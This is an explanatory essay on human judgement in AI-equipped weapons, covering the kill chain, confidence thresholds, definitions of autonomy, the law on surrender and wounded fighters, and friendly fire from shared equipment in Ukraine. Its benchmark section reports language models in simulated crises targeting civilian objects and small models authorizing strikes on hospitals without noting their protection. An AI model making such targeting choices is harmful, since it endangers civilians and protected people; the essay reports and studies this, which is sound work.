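# Human judgement and autonomy in AI-equipped weapons: battlefield context and misidentified equipment

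## How an AI-equipped weapon selects and attacks a target

An AI-equipped weapon uses trained software for at least one part of an attack: navigating, finding a target, identifying it, tracking it or striking it. The best-known examples are small drones that carry a camera, a computer and an explosive charge, but missiles, gun turrets and uncrewed boats can carry similar software. The software can often tell a tank from a truck. It is harder to determine whose tank it is and whether the law of war allows an attack on it at that moment, because the image often doesn't contain the necessary information. A mistake about any of these is a misidentification. When the mistake leads to an attack on one's own side or an ally, soldiers call it friendly fire. The danger is greater where both armies use the same vehicles and drones and wear similar uniforms, as in Ukraine.

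How much a human decision helps depends on where in the attack it falls and on what the person can see at that point. Soldiers call the chain of events in an attack a "kill chain". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) also records the term "detect-to-engage" sequence, in which "engage" means attack. Armies divide the chain in various ways, but seven steps cover an attack by a small drone: search, detection, classification, a check of allegiance and status, selection, approach and strike. For example, a drone crew might have a report of armoured vehicles near a wood and orders to attack them.

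### Search and detection

During the search, the drone flies towards the wood while its camera films the ground. People choose the area and usually fly the drone. Software may hold it steady, keep it on its route, or work out its position from the view below when jamming blocks satellite navigation. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission as needing three to six people for one drone to hit one target. They include a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. The paper also calls navigation assistance and automatic target recognition routine in Ukraine, so the software mostly works alongside such a crew.

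Detection means finding that something is there. The software draws a box on the operator's screen around a part of the image that looks like an object. If a vehicle is under a camouflage net and the software draws no box around it, a tired operator may miss it too.

### Classification and the confidence score

Next, a program called a recognition model assigns the object to a class such as "tank", "truck" or "person". This task is called target recognition.

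The model starts as a large formula, typically with millions of adjustable numbers, and its first answers are useless. To train it, people collect thousands of pictures, draw a box around each object and label it with its class. A training program runs a picture through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly so that the right class would score higher next time. After many passes through the collection, the formula also gives useful answers for new pictures if they resemble the old ones. Nobody gives the model a description of a tank, so it learns whatever in the pixels went along with the label, which may be the turret and the tracks, and may also be the mud around most of the tanks in the collection.

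For each new object, the formula gives one raw number per class. Many models then use a standard function called softmax to convert the raw numbers into shares that add up to 1. If z_i is the raw number for class *i*, its share is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all the classes. If the raw numbers are 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for tractor, the shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the screen shows "tank, 0.84", where 0.84 is the confidence score.

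The score of 0.84 reflects how strongly the picture fits "tank" compared with the other classes on the list. It does not necessarily mean there is an 84 per cent chance that the object is a tank. If the list has no entry for combine harvesters and none for "something else", the system will label a combine harvester as a tank, a truck or a tractor, and may give that label a high score.

Somebody therefore has to set a threshold, the score above which the software reports a target or, in a weapon that attacks by itself, the weapon attacks. Suppose such a weapon passes over 1,000 vehicles: 100 tanks and 900 trucks, buses and farm machines. The figures below are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

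| Attack threshold | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks on the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 47% |

At a low threshold, the weapon attacks nearly every tank but also destroys many buses. Raising the threshold spares most of the buses, but the weapon then misses two tanks in five. Reducing both errors requires a better model, a better image or information from another source. The people who set the threshold therefore have to judge which mistake is worse, possibly long before the drone takes off.

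The share of attacks that are wrong also depends on where the weapon is used. If the threshold stays at 0.9 and the weapon flies over a district with the same 900 other vehicles but only 10 tanks, then at the same error rates it attacks 6 tanks and 5 other vehicles. Nearly half of its attacks are now wrong, although the software has not changed.

### The check of allegiance and status

If the model correctly identifies the object by the wood as a tank, it has established the object's class, meaning what it is. The tank also has an allegiance, the side it belongs to, and a status, which is whether the law of war allows an attack on it at that moment. If the crew of an enemy tank surrenders, attacking it becomes unlawful, even though the tank may look exactly as it did a minute earlier.

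If both armies drive T-72s, a confidence threshold cannot separate friendly tanks from hostile ones, because the score reflects whether the object is a tank and will be about the same for both. Evidence of allegiance has to come from painted markings, the position reports of friendly units, the direction in which the tank is moving, or identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly platform answers a coded query. A correct answer indicates a friend, but the lack of one does not prove that the tank is hostile, because a friendly tank may have a broken IFF set or none at all. Software can combine some of this evidence. For example, Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management system that CSIS describes, includes friend-or-foe identification. In a crew like the one by the wood, a person still has to combine the evidence.

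A target's status matters under three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

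A class label such as "tank" does not establish that an attack is proportionate or that the attacker has taken the required precautions. Proportionality may depend on a bus parked next to the tank, and precaution on a radio message from two minutes ago. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, infers that nobody could lawfully use such a weapon unless it understood context and could tell proper targets from improper ones. This inference is a little hasty, because the rules bind the people who use the weapon, and a commander who sends it against a column of enemy tanks in an empty desert has already supplied much of the context. The inference is stronger where the scene can change after a person last looks at it.

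### Selection: in, on or out of the loop

Selection means choosing a particular object to attack. With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each attack. With a **human on the loop**, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a **human out of the loop**, nobody approves the attack or can stop it after launch.

The most widely quoted official definition of an autonomous weapon turns on the same step. In January 2023 the US Department of Defense (DoD) reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if after its activation it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days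 to update the directive.)

The "loop" terms don't match DoD's terms exactly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, roughly matches "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" with a type that DoD calls operator-supervised. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for the US Congress, equates the definition of an autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop". But the directive expressly counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, because the attack can go ahead without any action by the operator. *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop. The term can therefore mean either that a person must approve an attack or only that a person has the chance to stop it.

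The directive defines an operator's selection strictly. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A drone ordered to "attack any T-72 in this square" is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose both the model and the square. This distinction is sensible because the order fixes the class of target, which software recognizes best, but leaves the weapon to choose individual tanks, and that choice depends on each tank's allegiance and status.

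The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, a United Nations forum in Geneva, spent years on a description of these weapons. One version referred to weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from a disarmament group, lists the proposal to add "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) includes the word, in the phrase "identify, select, and engage". With this addition, a state might argue that a weapon falls outside the description if a person identifies the target. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript of the group's talks, the chair explained that a weapon still fits the description if people set a class of targets and the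 weapon picks the objects within it.

All of these definitions attach autonomy to functions. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) explain that under the standard view, autonomy depends on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A weapon can do everything else by itself without being autonomous. DoD allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot, and home in. So the drone by the wood could fly the whole route, find the tank, identify it and follow it by itself without being autonomous, as long as it needed a person's approval to strike. Yet very simple devices can be autonomous. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, which by the early 1990s could find and attack radar transmitters by itself, and Lundgren and Wood point out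 that even landmines are autonomous under the standard view.

Sometimes only the operating procedure determines whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, so inspecting the weapon alone would not show which it is. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security interprets this to mean that a drone that could operate autonomously is used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

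Weapons that operate with humans out of the loop are harder to document. Just Security cites reports that the V2U, a Russian drone, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, so the V2U's real abilities are uncertain.

A person on the loop protects against a wrong choice only if they have time to notice it. *Warfare* cites Phalanx, a US Navy gun system, and Israel's Iron Dome as examples where a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes US targeting doctrine from April 2026 that nonetheless foresees a change from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official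 told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Selection can also happen far from the drone. Command software called a decision-support system may combine feeds from many sensors and propose or rank targets for people, who then order the attack. Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon start selecting targets and ordering strikes without a human operator, and they want the US definition to cover it when it does.

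### Approach and strike

Once the commander has approved the tank as a target, the drone flies at it. Jamming near the target, or a hill between the drone and its pilot, can cut the radio link in the last seconds. To handle this, terminal guidance software follows the chosen object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it, with or without the link. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, worked this way, with people doing most of the flying and giving up control only for the final dive.

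Terminal guidance of this kind tracks the target's shape without rechecking its allegiance or status, and it can switch from the chosen vehicle to a similar one beside it. The pilot can turn the drone away if a white flag or an ambulance comes into view, but only while the link lasts. After the link is lost, the drone continues the approved attack whatever happens on the ground, unless its designers have built in a condition for breaking off.

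The longer the gap between approval and strike, the more changes on the battlefield the approval has to cover. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but the software now finds single tanks that may not have belonged to it. The 2023 directive does not specify whether the swarm may attack them one by one.

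## Why battlefield context is hard for software to judge

A commander's approval can go out of date because a target's status can change faster than its appearance. This happens occasionally to tanks and very often to people. A soldier who was a lawful target when the drone took off may have his hands in the air or a tourniquet on his leg when it arrives.

### What an attacker has to know about a person

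The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and binds both Russia and Ukraine. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). This covers people who have fallen into enemy hands, clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or become unable to defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article also protects people whom the attacker should have recognized as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse.

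Surrender should be the easiest of these to recognize, because the law requires a clear signal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, uses this point to answer the common objection that software would have to read minds. It argues that software only has to notice a white flag, or a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, and that some existing weapons can already recognize such gestures.

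A single camera frame doesn't show the order of events. A man with his arms up may have just dropped his rifle or may be about to throw something. If he surrenders by shouting, a camera records nothing useful. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) pointed out that telling that a soldier has dropped his weapon and left cover is much harder than telling that he is a soldier. Because the signals of surrender vary with the situation, he added, a machine would also have to interpret intentions. He expected both problems to last for perhaps several decades, partly because even the best systems then could not reliably recognise objects from a moving platform. Drones in Ukraine now do this routinely, so that part of his case is out of date, but his point about context has held up better.

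A surrender also takes time. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a Geneva security centre, separates the attempt to surrender from its processing and completion. According to a legal commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, a soldier becomes a prisoner of war only once he is in the enemy's power, and the ban on attacking people who are out of the fight protects him until then. A drone can't search a prisoner or lead him away, so a soldier who surrenders to one may wait a long time to be taken prisoner, in view of other drones that didn't see him surrender.

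A wound protects a fighter only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. A badly injured soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target, so the attacker needs to know what the soldier can still do. Someone lying in a ditch may be dead, unconscious, asleep, taking cover or waiting with a rifle under him. Even people a few metres away struggle to tell. *Keep the Human in the Loop*, an essay by Reed, an American who fought in Ukraine, describes a hypothetical captured position where the law forbids killing the helpless wounded, but one of the wounded may be reaching for a grenade.

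How much an attacker must find out depends partly on where he is, because courts judge his decision by the information reasonably available to him at the time. *Bombs, Bots* concludes that infantry clearing a trench must notice wounds that a helicopter crew could not, and that a weapon isn't unlawful merely because its user sees less. This reasoning should have a limit, because a hovering drone can often provide a longer, closer view than a helicopter crew has, and a commander who picks a drone with a poor camera is partly responsible for what he can't see. He also remains bound by the duty of precaution. Elsewhere the article accepts a stricter rule, under which attackers must either be able to recognize incapacitated enemies or hold fire unless an enemy is clearly not incapacitated.

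*Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British organization Article 36, sets out the rule that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who buries a mine at dawn is a lawful target while he buries it, but by lunch he is generally protected again unless he has joined an armed group as a regular fighter. A picture of him eating lunch can't show what he did earlier, and even one taken at dawn may not show whether he is burying a mine or a water pipe.

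Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who can't decide whether someone is a civilian must treat the person as one. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold for doubt, so somebody must choose one if a weapon has to apply the rule by itself. The confidence score is a poor basis for that threshold because a shepherd with a stick may get a high score for "fighter", just as the combine harvester was labelled as a tank.

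### A figure crouching by a road

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the example of a child crouched at a roadside who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Suppose a drone finds such a figure at dusk, beside a road that supply trucks use. Both hands are near the ground, and the image is too coarse to show the figure's age.

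The law forbids attacking a child who is playing, a wounded civilian, or a wounded fighter who can no longer defend himself. If the person is hiding, whether an attack is lawful depends on who they are. A civilian stays protected, but a soldier remains a lawful target because taking cover is not surrender. A person laying a bomb for the trucks is taking a direct part in hostilities, and an attack may be lawful while that lasts.

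| Fact | What it helps to decide | Can the drone's camera supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Height and build | Child or adult | Roughly from a low angle, poorly from straight above |
| What the hands are doing | Playing, digging or holding a wound | Sometimes, if the drone comes close and the body isn't in the way |
| Movement over several minutes | Whether the person is hurt, and whether they leave something behind | Yes, if the drone can wait |
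| Shelling or a crash just before | Hurt or hiding | Only if the drone was already there |
| Uniform or weapon | Soldier or civilian, if hiding | Sometimes, in good light |
| Bombs found on this road lately | Laying a bomb | No, this comes from patrol reports |
| Children who usually play here | Playing | No, this comes from people who know the place |
| When the next trucks are due | How long the crew can wait | No, this comes from the transport schedule |

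The facts that the camera can't supply matter a great deal, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that one in 200 people who crouch beside this road is laying a bomb, so the odds are 1 to 199. Each new sign changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (how often bomb layers show the sign ÷ how often other people show it)

Say that hands working at the ground are three times as common among bomb layers as among other people, and a digging tool ten times as common. The odds become 30 to 199, which is a chance of about 13 per cent. An attack would hit someone who isn't laying a bomb about seven times in eight, even after two suspicious signs. Now suppose patrols have found so many bombs on this stretch that one crouching person in ten is laying one. The same two signs then give odds of 30 to 9, or about 77 per cent. The picture is identical in both cases, and the difference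 comes entirely from the patrol reports. (All these figures are invented. The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent, and they aren't quite: anyone with a digging tool is likely to have their hands near the ground.)

Besides attacking or flying on, a crew in doubt can send the drone lower, wait ten minutes, ask the nearest patrol, or stop the trucks. Stopping the trucks removes most of the urgency, but nothing in the image suggests that option. If a weapon is designed only to strike or not strike, a better camera won't add it.

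### What Ramos's firefight proves

Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. One was hit by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

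Ramos uses this story to argue that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat. It is odd evidence for that, because highly trained people with radios and air support made every decision in it. The three reports also may not have been independent. Once the platoon had heard that an enemy was closing in, the snipers and then the machine-gunners could easily have mistaken any movement on the ridge for that enemy. They probably most needed to know where the other Rangers were, and that information would have helped a person or a machine equally.

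Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He objects only to letting it make the decision, because AI "computes; it does not judge". In his account, a computer compares pixels with learned patterns, while a soldier infers intent from behaviour and social cues. This argument is weak, since describing how software works doesn't show how often it is wrong. His better point is that ground combat is chaotic and the enemy deliberately tries to look like something else, so the patterns a model learned in training may not hold.

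The story does support keeping people involved in another way. Ramos learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A drone that has lost its link can't receive such a call or take responsibility.

Ramos makes an exception for uncluttered settings such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace, where he thinks autonomous weapons may work. *Bombs, Bots* argues from the other side but reaches a similar view. It argues that when regular armies fight each other and the aim is to destroy equipment, distinction is often a simple matter of recognizing objects, although attackers must still consider civilians nearby. The two therefore disagree mostly about people on the ground. Their shared exception is also flawed, because an aircraft is easier to find in an empty sky, but the empty sky doesn't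 show whose it is.

### Whether the facts are in the sensor data

Campaigners often state the case with fewer qualifications than Ramos does. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child, let alone recognize surrender, and that algorithms "perceive patterns, not context". Objections of this kind tend to conflate three claims: that the facts are missing from the sensor data, that software couldn't use them, and that a machine shouldn't decide even if it could. Each claim has a different remedy. If facts are missing, the remedy is more sensors, more time or a radio call. If software uses the facts poorly, the remedy is better software or a person. If a machine should never decide, neither better data nor better software will help.

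One way to test whether a drone's footage lacks necessary facts is to show it to an experienced soldier who knows nothing else about the place. If he can't tell whether a crouching figure is laying a bomb, the data is insufficient, and involving him in the decision won't fix that. This is true of many real scenes, and it is as much a problem for a remote operator as for software. *IntentVLM* (2026), a paper on recognizing intentions in video, explains that observers infer an intention from behaviour, context, prior knowledge and communicative cues. Footage supplies the behaviour and some of the cues, and a local soldier may supply the rest. Software could use some of what he knows, but only if someone has recorded it in a form the software can read, and few people record details such as where the village children play.

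Longer footage helps with some of this. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five vision-language models, programs that take images and text and answer in text, on images of battlefield wounds being treated. The researchers repeated the test for 204 multi-frame questions using only the first frame. Accuracy fell by 7.8 to 12.7 percentage points for four models, and by a statistically insignificant 2.5 points for the fifth. The test covered medical treatment rather than surrender, but the result suggests that a weapon that decides from one frame misses information that more frames would provide.

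### Whether software can use the facts

Researchers have mostly used written questions to test how well software judges battlefield context, and the best models answer questions about the rules accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best model averaged 95.4 per cent and the worst 81.1 per cent, where guessing among the three options would give about 33. But the questions supply the facts. In one, the model is told that an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and has to choose which legal constraint applies, whereas a weapon would first have to detect the civilians.

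*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which eight models received 322 prompts that openly sought breaches of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, but it is seldom so obvious whether a real attack is illegal.

Models perform worse when they have to act. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. One of them, GPT-4o, shared first place in ARMOR 2025, so a model can evidently do well on a test of the rules and still choose the wrong target.

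*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these tests. It tests nine models' decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with complications such as human shields and protected sites. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied at only 31.0 to 38.5 per cent, and often authorized strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

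Li and colleagues attribute most breaches to a failure to notice the constraint, because models that mentioned more constraints also broke fewer. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only nine models and a larger model would probably do better at both. Three of the nine also served as judges, using checklists written by military lawyers. Still, the gap between 92 and 31 per cent is far too large to be explained by generous grading.

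The small models matter most for drones, because jamming may cut a drone off from a data centre. They took about 30 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, while Li and colleagues set the tactical limit at 5 seconds. Compressing the models to run faster made them perform worse. Compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent in one model, Llama-3.2-3B, and most decisions still came too late.

Tests with pictures examine how models interpret what they see, a step that written tests skip. *How Well Can Vison-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025) asked four models what people in images intended. The GPT-based models did best and recognized intentions such as praying and bullying, but all four mistook a priest's cassock and stole for graduation robes and so misread the scene. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes worse mistakes.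 Models guessed that people in turbans were farmers, and one took a picture of an African man for a police mugshot and labelled him a criminal. In a war where some fighters dress like farmers, guessing from appearance could get farmers killed as suspected fighters, or let fighters mistaken for farmers kill others.

These results show that software can sometimes use context. When a person writes out the relevant facts, a large model usually applies the law to them correctly, and models released since these tests are probably better at it. There is much less evidence that a small model can do this when it must extract the facts from video itself. None of the tests showed a model an aerial view of a surrendering soldier, the case that critics and defenders argue about most.

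### Whether a machine should decide even if it could

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, makes the best-known argument for letting machines decide. Arkin compares the machine with the soldier who would otherwise be there, and soldiers commit war crimes. They shoot out of fear, take revenge for dead friends, and interpret what they see to fit what they already expect, which may be what happened to Ramos's platoon. A robot has no anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain, even at the risk of being destroyed. Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the law better than people do, and that fewer civilians would then die even if the robots remained imperfect. He didn't claim that robots could already do this in 2010.

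Other writers support his view of people. Reed repeats a published account by a former member of his unit in Ukraine, who said that men in the unit shot bound prisoners after a fight. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (2026) that even drone pilots far from the front suffer fatigue and distress, which lead to mistakes.

Arkin's best point is that a drone doesn't have to protect itself, so it can circle to allow more time for a decision. A frightened soldier may have half a second to decide whether a crouching figure is a threat.

 

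But staying calm doesn't give a weapon the facts it lacks. And when a target is uncertain, a drone holds its fire only if its makers and commanders want it to. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes a Ukrainian drone maker on a swarm that attacked a selected area near Bakhmut: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Although a weapon used this way feels no anger, it gives nobody a chance to surrender.

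Sparrow's reply to arguments like Arkin's depends on how long targets have to surrender. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could never recognize surrender. He also accepts some weapons that, like artillery shells, can't recognize it, if their targets have little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. A drone that hunts for hours is different, because many people may try to surrender to it during that time. This distinction fits the law's concern with what an attacker can feasibly check, and it allows a short terminal dive but counts against a long autonomous patrol.

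In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war already presupposes human judgement, because a decision to kill requires someone to weigh the reasons for it, and a machine that produces the same answer has not done so. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow asks a related question, whether killing by machine fails to respect the enemy as a human being. No benchmark could refute either view. But if machines killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would mean more civilian deaths, and those who defend it would have to say how many are acceptable.

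The objection also applies more strongly to some devices than to others. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, a 2026 Jacobin interview, Sparrow says that a modern anti-tank mine in a sense chooses its target, since it can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but that it is hard to get too worried about that. He finds it easier to see something wrong with an AI model choosing targets.

Accountability is a more practical reason for a human to make the decision. Zampaglione and colleagues set out the argument that nobody can sensibly hold a weapon responsible for what it does. A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that the commander who launched the weapon remains responsible, as Ramos was for his platoon's fire. That answer works if the commander could foresee roughly what the weapon would attack, which becomes harder the longer the weapon searches and the more the scene changes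 after launch.

People also consider more than the law when they decide whether to attack. In the summer of 2022, in the forests of the Kharkiv region, Reed asked his platoon commander for permission to drop a grenade from a small drone on a Russian observation post. The post was probably a lawful target, but the commander refused because the sector was quiet and the Russians would take revenge. Software that followed the law of war perfectly would not have refused the strike unless someone had programmed it to consider retaliation.

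## How the same equipment on both sides causes misidentification

Reed's platoon commander could weigh the risk of revenge because he already knew the observation post was Russian. With a moving tank, the hardest thing to find out is often which side it belongs to.

If T-72s make up half of each army's tanks in an area, identifying a tank as a T-72 does not change the odds that it is hostile. Under Bayes' rule, the label multiplies those odds by one, and a sharper camera or more training data would not change that. Other evidence, such as markings or direction of travel, can change the odds, but it can also mislead. A friendly tank returning from a raid, for example, approaches from the enemy's side, as an attacker would.

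### Shared equipment in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both started the war with large stocks of Soviet-designed armour. Two lists on the website Oryx give the best public picture of the overlap, because their contributors count only losses they can find in photographs or video. They had counted 4,407 Russian tanks by late June 2026 (Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues, 2022) and 1,440 Ukrainian tanks by 10 July (Janovsky, naalsio26 and colleagues, 2022).

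| Tank | Ukrainian losses | Russian losses |
|---|---|---|
| T-64BV | 493 | 97 |
| T-72AV | 86 | 28 |
| T-72B | 60 | 365 |

Losses are only a rough guide to which tanks each army uses, but if they reflect the fleets, a tank's exact model helps show which side it belongs to. T-64BVs make up 34 per cent of Ukraine's tank losses and 2 per cent of Russia's, so a confirmed T-64BV multiplies the odds that a tank is Ukrainian by about 16. A confirmed T-72B multiplies the odds that it is Russian by only about two. Software that reports only "tank" cannot use either difference.

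The overlap has probably grown during the war. Janovsky told The Moscow Times (2025) that modern tanks such as the T-80BVM dominated the Russian list at first, but that Russia replaced them with older ones, and the T-72B became one of the most common entries. Both sides also use the BMP-1, BMP-2 and MT-LB, troop carriers designed in the 1960s and 1970s. Janovsky counts 3,600 BMP-1s and BMP-2s and 2,150 MT-LBs among Russia's permanent losses (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

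Capture mixes the fleets further. The Oryx lists include 538 Russian tanks that Ukraine captured and 151 Ukrainian tanks that Russia captured. Even models that only one army ordered end up on both sides. Militarnyi's *Soldiers of the 92nd Assault Brigade Captured a Russian T-80BVM Tank* reports a capture from January 2026 and gives a total of 35 captured tanks of that model. Russia has captured 36 tanks of a T-64BV version that Ukraine modernised in 2017.

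It is less clear how many captured tanks fight again. Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders lose at least 2,000 tanks in hostilities on Ukrainian territory* repeats a 2023 claim by DW, the German broadcaster, that Ukraine was using all 544 tanks it had captured by then. That claim is too strong, since Oryx records captures rather than reuse, and some of its entries read "captured and stripped". But Oryx's lists also obscure some reuse, because when an army loses a tank it had captured, Oryx counts the loss only for the original owner. A T-72B destroyed with a Ukrainian crew inside may therefore be listed as a Russian loss.

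Drones are even harder to tell apart, because both armies fly small commercial quadcopters. DefenseMirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine* describes units on both sides shooting down drones from other units of their own army. Radio signals don't always distinguish friendly drones from enemy ones either. A Ukrainian drone operator told the reporter Sinéad Baker that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones use the same frequencies as Russia's Zala drones, so jamming aimed at a Zala can bring down a Shark.

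Many soldiers on both sides wear similar camouflage and wrap coloured tape around their arms and helmets so their comrades can recognise them. According to Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops*, Ukrainian developers train drones on video of Russian soldiers so the software learns their uniforms and movements. The article gives no error rate, and software in Ukraine has already classed a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. The article cites a report by the journalist David Kirichenko, who asks what happens if Russian soldiers change into civilian clothes, but they could also simply change their tape.

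### Painted signs and tape

Armies have long used paint to distinguish equipment that looks alike. On the night of 11 July 1943, American gunners on ships and on land shot down 23 American transport planes over Sicily. The Allies painted bold stripes on their aircraft before the Normandy landings a year later. In Ukraine, Russian crews painted the letter Z on their vehicles, possibly because both sides had the same types of vehicle. Ukrainian crews responded by marking theirs with flags, crosses and triangles.

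Mud, dust or snow can cover such a sign within an hour. A drone directly overhead films the roof of the turret and misses a triangle on its side. The T-80BVM that Ukrainian troops captured in January 2026 had a cage of mesh and rope around the sides and rear of its turret, which can hide a sign painted there. At night, a thermal camera may not show the sign, because the paint is as warm as the armour beneath it. Some armies therefore fit panels that stand out in a thermal image.

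All of these failures make a friendly tank look unmarked. An enemy tank can also be made to look friendly by copying the markings with paint or tape. Article 39 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking under the enemy's emblems or in his uniform, but a drone's targeting can't rely on the enemy obeying it. A captured tank can lead to a friend being mistaken for an enemy or an enemy for a friend, because it carries the markings of the army that lost it until its new crew repaints it.

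An army can defeat copying of its identification signs by changing them often. But a recognition model trained on a triangle may not recognise a cross, so every change also requires new pictures, new training and an update to every drone.

### How many nominated tanks are friendly

Suppose that software nominates a tank as a target whenever it finds no friendly marking on it. This happens for 98 per cent of enemy tanks; the other 2 per cent carry a copied or captured sign. It also happens for 30 per cent of friendly tanks, because of mud, cages and bad angles. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the share of nominated tanks that are friendly:

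friendly share = (F × 0.30) ÷ (F × 0.30 + E × 0.98)

F is the share of tanks in the area that are friendly, and E is the share that are enemy. If 90 per cent are enemy, the result is 0.030 ÷ 0.912, or 3.3 per cent. If half are enemy, it is 0.150 ÷ 0.640, or 23.4 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 tanks.

| | 90% of tanks are enemy | 50% of tanks are enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks nominated | 882 of 900 | 490 of 500 |
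| Friendly tanks nominated | 30 of 100 | 150 of 500 |
| Friendly share of nominations | 3.3% | 23.4% |
| Friendly tanks in 200 nominations | about 7 | about 47 |

The software performs equally well in both areas, and any friendly tank it examines has the same 30 per cent chance of being nominated, but the consequences of acting on its nominations differ. If a commander attacked every nominated tank, he would hit one of his own for every 29 enemy tanks in the first area, and one for every three in the second. No sensible commander would accept the second ratio. He might accept the first for a strike well behind enemy lines, especially if someone can check the nominations against unit reports, but the loss would still be heavy, because seven T-72s carry 21 soldiers.

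The software now misses the marking on three friendly tanks in ten. It would have to miss only one in 30 to bring the mixed area down to 3.3 per cent, and no software can do that if the mud covers the paint.

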